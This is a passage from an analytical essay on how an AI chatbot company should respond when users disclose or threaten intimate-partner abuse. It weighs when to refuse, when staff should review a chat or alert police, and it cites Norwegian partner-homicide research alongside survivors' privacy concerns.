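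In conversation C, a man wants a message that will make his wife share her phone's location. The chatbot would decline to pressure her but could draft a request that she is free to refuse. If he mentioned that she had moved out on Sunday, the chatbot should not write even that request, because he may be trying to find her when she doesn't want to be found. His request would still not go to a reviewer, because many worried husbands would ask the same thing after a separation and he has not described abusing or following her.

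In conversation D, a woman replays what her controlling former husband did to her. The chatbot would let her continue and rewrite the character's replies. If it asked whether any of the story really happened, she could answer or ignore the question. Suppose she then wrote that he came back last night and choked her. This is almost the same fact as the one added to conversation A, but the outcome is different because the victim is the one typing. The chatbot would ask whether she is safe now, tell her that choking can cause injuries that don't show at first, and offer to put her in touch with a specialist or the emergency services, but it would let her decide whether anyone else found out.

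### The case for acting earlier, and for not looking

People who want earlier action can point to the changed version of conversation A, in which the man has admitted to one of the main warning signs for murder, yet nobody tells the police or his wife. Vølstad and colleagues describe research on 224 partner killings in Norway between 1990 and 2020. There had been earlier violence in 72% of the cases, and 80% of the killers had been in touch with services beforehand. But where the killer had been in contact with professionals, the professionals passed on information about the risk in only 14.5% of cases.

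McGlynn and colleagues also argue that rules based on "clear intent" miss abuse that people express indirectly or gradually. They are discussing what a chatbot should refuse to do, but the point also applies to reports. The policy's threshold may lead to a report on a man who blurts out a threat in anger but not on a careful abuser who never states a clear intent.

The Norwegian figures cover only cases that ended in a killing. To know whether earlier reports would help, we would need to know how many men with the same warning signs never killed anyone, and how a report would have affected their partners. The professionals had also met the people concerned, and could often have passed information to a colleague instead of the police. Still, the objection is strong enough that a company should be open to changing its threshold. It could ask specialists to review closed cases every year, with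 names removed, and lower the threshold for types of disclosure where the specialists agree a report would have helped.

Opponents of monitoring object that software would have to process every message to find the few that a reviewer should read, and that users would know a person might see what they write. The surveys of survivors show that the prospect of a report makes people hold back, while no study shows that a report based on a chat has protected anyone. Promising not to report victims may not reassure them, because a woman would have to trust the software to recognise that she is the victim, and she may have met police officers who failed to do so.

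This is a good argument against looking for coercive control in general, but a weaker one against emergency reports, because a company that has seen a believable threat to kill someone tonight has little reason to wait for a study. Critics could reply that the company should not have been looking. Under a consistent version of their position, the chatbot would still object, refuse and suggest services within the conversation, but staff would open a chat only when the user asked them to or when someone outside, such as a frightened former partner, sent a credible warning. That would protect privacy much better, but the company would miss a man who told only his chatbot that he was going to kill someone, and nobody knows how many such men there are.
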